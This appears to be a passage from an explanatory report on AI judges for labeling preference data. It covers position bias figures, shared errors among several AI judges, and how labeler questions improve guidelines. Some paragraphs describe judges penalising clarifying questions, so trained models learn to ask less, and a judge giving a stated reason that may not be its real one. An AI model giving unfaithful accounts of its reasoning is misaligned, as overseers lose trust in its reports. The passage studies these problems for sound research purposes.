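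When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the answers in 2023, they also counted how often a judge picked the same position both times. The largest version of PaLM 2 did so on 18% of pairs, the middle version on 21% and the smallest on 56%. Random guessing would produce 50%, so the smallest model was no more consistent than random guessing. In the pairs where a model picked the same position twice, the smallest chose the second answer 99% of the time, while the largest chose the first 94% of the time.

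Later work found a preference for the second answer in other models too. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) reports that agreement between AI and human labels rose from 63.0% to 69.3% when the answer people preferred moved from first place to second. If people preferred the first and second answers equally often, these figures would mean that the judge picked the second answer about 53% of the time. Even such a mild preference can raise or lower a judge's measured agreement by several points, depending on the order of the answers.

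Newer models have not all overcome the problem. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three inexpensive models on SummEval, a set of news summaries, and counted the verdicts that depended on the order:

| Judge | Order-dependent verdicts | First place both times | Second place both times | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 27% | 48% | 25% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 8% | 83% | 9% |
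| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 0.1% | 87% | 12% |

These are counts, not rates, but if the models judged the same pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts more than six times as often as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Nearly all of those with a clear pattern favoured the second position. A developer therefore cannot assume that a recent model from a leading company is free of position bias, although these results do not cover the companies' strongest models.

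Swapping the order of the answers and combining the results is a fairly easy precaution, but it helps some models more than others. In *LCES* (2025), models graded essays by comparing them two at a time. The paper measured their agreement with human grades using a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. On one set of essays, correcting for position raised the score of Mistral-7B, a small model, from 0.510 to 0.536. GPT-4o, which was less sensitive to order, went from 0.648 to 0.645.

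People may also favour a reply because of its position, but Dsouza and Kovatchev found no clear sign of this. Their students preferred the first reply 43% of the time and the second 37%. The students also scored the first replies higher when rating each reply on its own, so those replies were probably slightly better. This was a single group of students, and tired contractors might behave differently. Companies can guard against position bias in either kind of judge by randomising the order, as Ziegler and colleagues did in their final evaluations. This keeps one answer from having a systematic advantage, but an individual verdict may still depend on the order.

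### Errors that several AI judges share

A developer who doesn't trust one AI judge can use another to check its labels. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, explain how this can make a wrong label look more certain. In their example, the first judge prefers an answer that is longer but not better, and a second and a third judge approve the label. The developer can't tell from their agreement whether the label is right or all three judges favor long answers.

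With some invented numbers, suppose the first label has a 70% chance of being right. A checker approves a right label 80% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. If the checkers make independent mistakes, two approvals raise the chance that the label is right to 94%:

(0.7 × 0.8²) / (0.7 × 0.8² + 0.3 × 0.3²) = 0.94

Now suppose there is an even chance that the checkers share the first judge's bias toward length, in which case they also approve a wrong label 80% of the time. Two approvals then raise the probability that the label is right to only 80%. More approvals hardly help, because they can rule out a wrong label that independent checkers would have rejected, but not one that biased checkers would approve. Even a thousand approvals would leave the probability at about 82%.

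Yang and colleagues designed a system that decides what to do after each check without ruling out either explanation. It can accept the label, ask for another check, obtain a new label, send the case to an arbitrator or leave it unresolved. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, the system reduced the combined penalty for errors and checking by an average of 4.65%, compared with a method that tracked correctness and bias separately. The gain is modest, and the system requires a rough estimate of how likely each bias is, which a company may not have for a new guideline.

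Agreement between different models is also weak evidence that they agree with people. Dsouza and Kovatchev measured how predictable each reply was to several small models, and counted the more predictable reply as that model's choice. Pairs of models mostly had kappas above 0.8, compared with 0.43 to 0.48 for the students. Many of these pairs were two versions of the same model, but Mistral and Llama, from different companies, also agreed closely. When the models disagreed, it was rarely about the same items as the students, with an overlap below 0.07. A company using these models' disagreements to find difficult cases would therefore have missed most of the cases that divided people.

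The largest of these models had only 8 billion parameters, and predictability measures their judgment only indirectly. When the researchers asked the models directly for ratings, those ratings matched people's even less well. More capable judges would probably do better, but using several judges is not always enough to match human annotators. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports that a group of AI annotators agreed with domain experts about 64% of the time, compared with about 70% for human annotators.

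### Questions as feedback on the guideline

When a labeler asks what a guideline means, its author learns that the text is unclear. Besides the chat room, OpenAI's 2020 summarisation team held office hours for such questions, and its labeling website let labelers explain a choice or object to a question. Before hiring a larger group to score summaries, the team also tested the instructions on a few labelers so it could fix confusing passages before collecting most of the labels.

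The researchers agreed 95% of the time on the comparisons they had discussed, which suggests that they needed these conversations too. Many of their disagreements were more likely oversights or different readings of the criteria, because talking would probably have resolved fewer of them if most had come from firmly held values. The reasons they gave one another could become new text in the guideline.

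An AI judge that can answer only "1" or "2" cannot ask for clarification. In Lee and colleagues' method, the closest substitute is a probability near one half, but that could mean that the answers are equally good, that the model cannot tell which is better, or that the instructions support both. A verdict that changes when the answers swap places is also hard to interpret, because the judge may favour whichever answer comes second.

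Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge chose a winner about as often when labelers disagreed as when they agreed. On MultiPref, their judge named a winner for 73.1% of the pairs on which labelers agreed and 73.8% of those on which they disagreed. The rate fell to 42.6% when most labelers had called the pair a tie. On HelpSteer2, the judge named a winner for 57.3% of the disputed pairs and 64.6% of the agreed ones. The author of the guideline could have seen a split vote among four labelers, but most of the disputed pairs would have looked settled if this judge had been the only one labeling them.

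The judges also tended to mark down models for asking questions. Zhang and colleagues found that, on unclear prompts, an AI judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several possible meanings, but 6.94 to those that asked the user which one they meant. Either can be a sensible response. A model trained on these scores would learn to ask less often, even when only the user could resolve the ambiguity.

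Developers can recover some of the lost feedback by comparing an AI judge's labels with an expert's, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 and its content policies in 2023. Once the experts had rewritten an unclear passage, GPT-4 could label the examples again using the new text. This is much faster than retraining a team of contractors, and the corrections are recorded in the policy itself instead of in a chat room that the next group of labelers may never see.

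But the experts learn only about problems in the examples they label. Suppose one item in 200 exposes a gap in the guideline. An expert who labels 100 random items has only a 39% chance of seeing at least one such item. Forty labelers who each label 100 items would see about 20, and only one labeler needs to ask about the gap. Companies could help experts find more of these problems by choosing unusual examples for them, or by sending them cases where AI judges disagree, although the judges may all miss the same problem.

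Who resolves the disagreement also matters, because clearer wording can make AI judges agree more with one another without making them agree more with people, as in *Agreement Without Alignment*. A guideline author who knows the intended meaning can correct a reading that every judge shares.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose a similar cycle for human labelers. A company would collect some labels, look for criteria that people interpret differently, revise the instructions and have the items labeled again. As a first check, they recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't simply remember their answers. For a project with 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. The repeated items would reveal people like Ana. To find people like Ben and Carla, they suggest more expensive methods, including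 interviews with 10 to 20 labelers about how they interpret the criteria.

A developer can ask an AI judge the same question at almost no cost, but its answer may not be the real reason for its choices. The judge that chose the answer citing Andrew Wakefield's paper gave relevance as its reason. An author who then rewrote the guideline's section on relevance would have changed the wrong passage.
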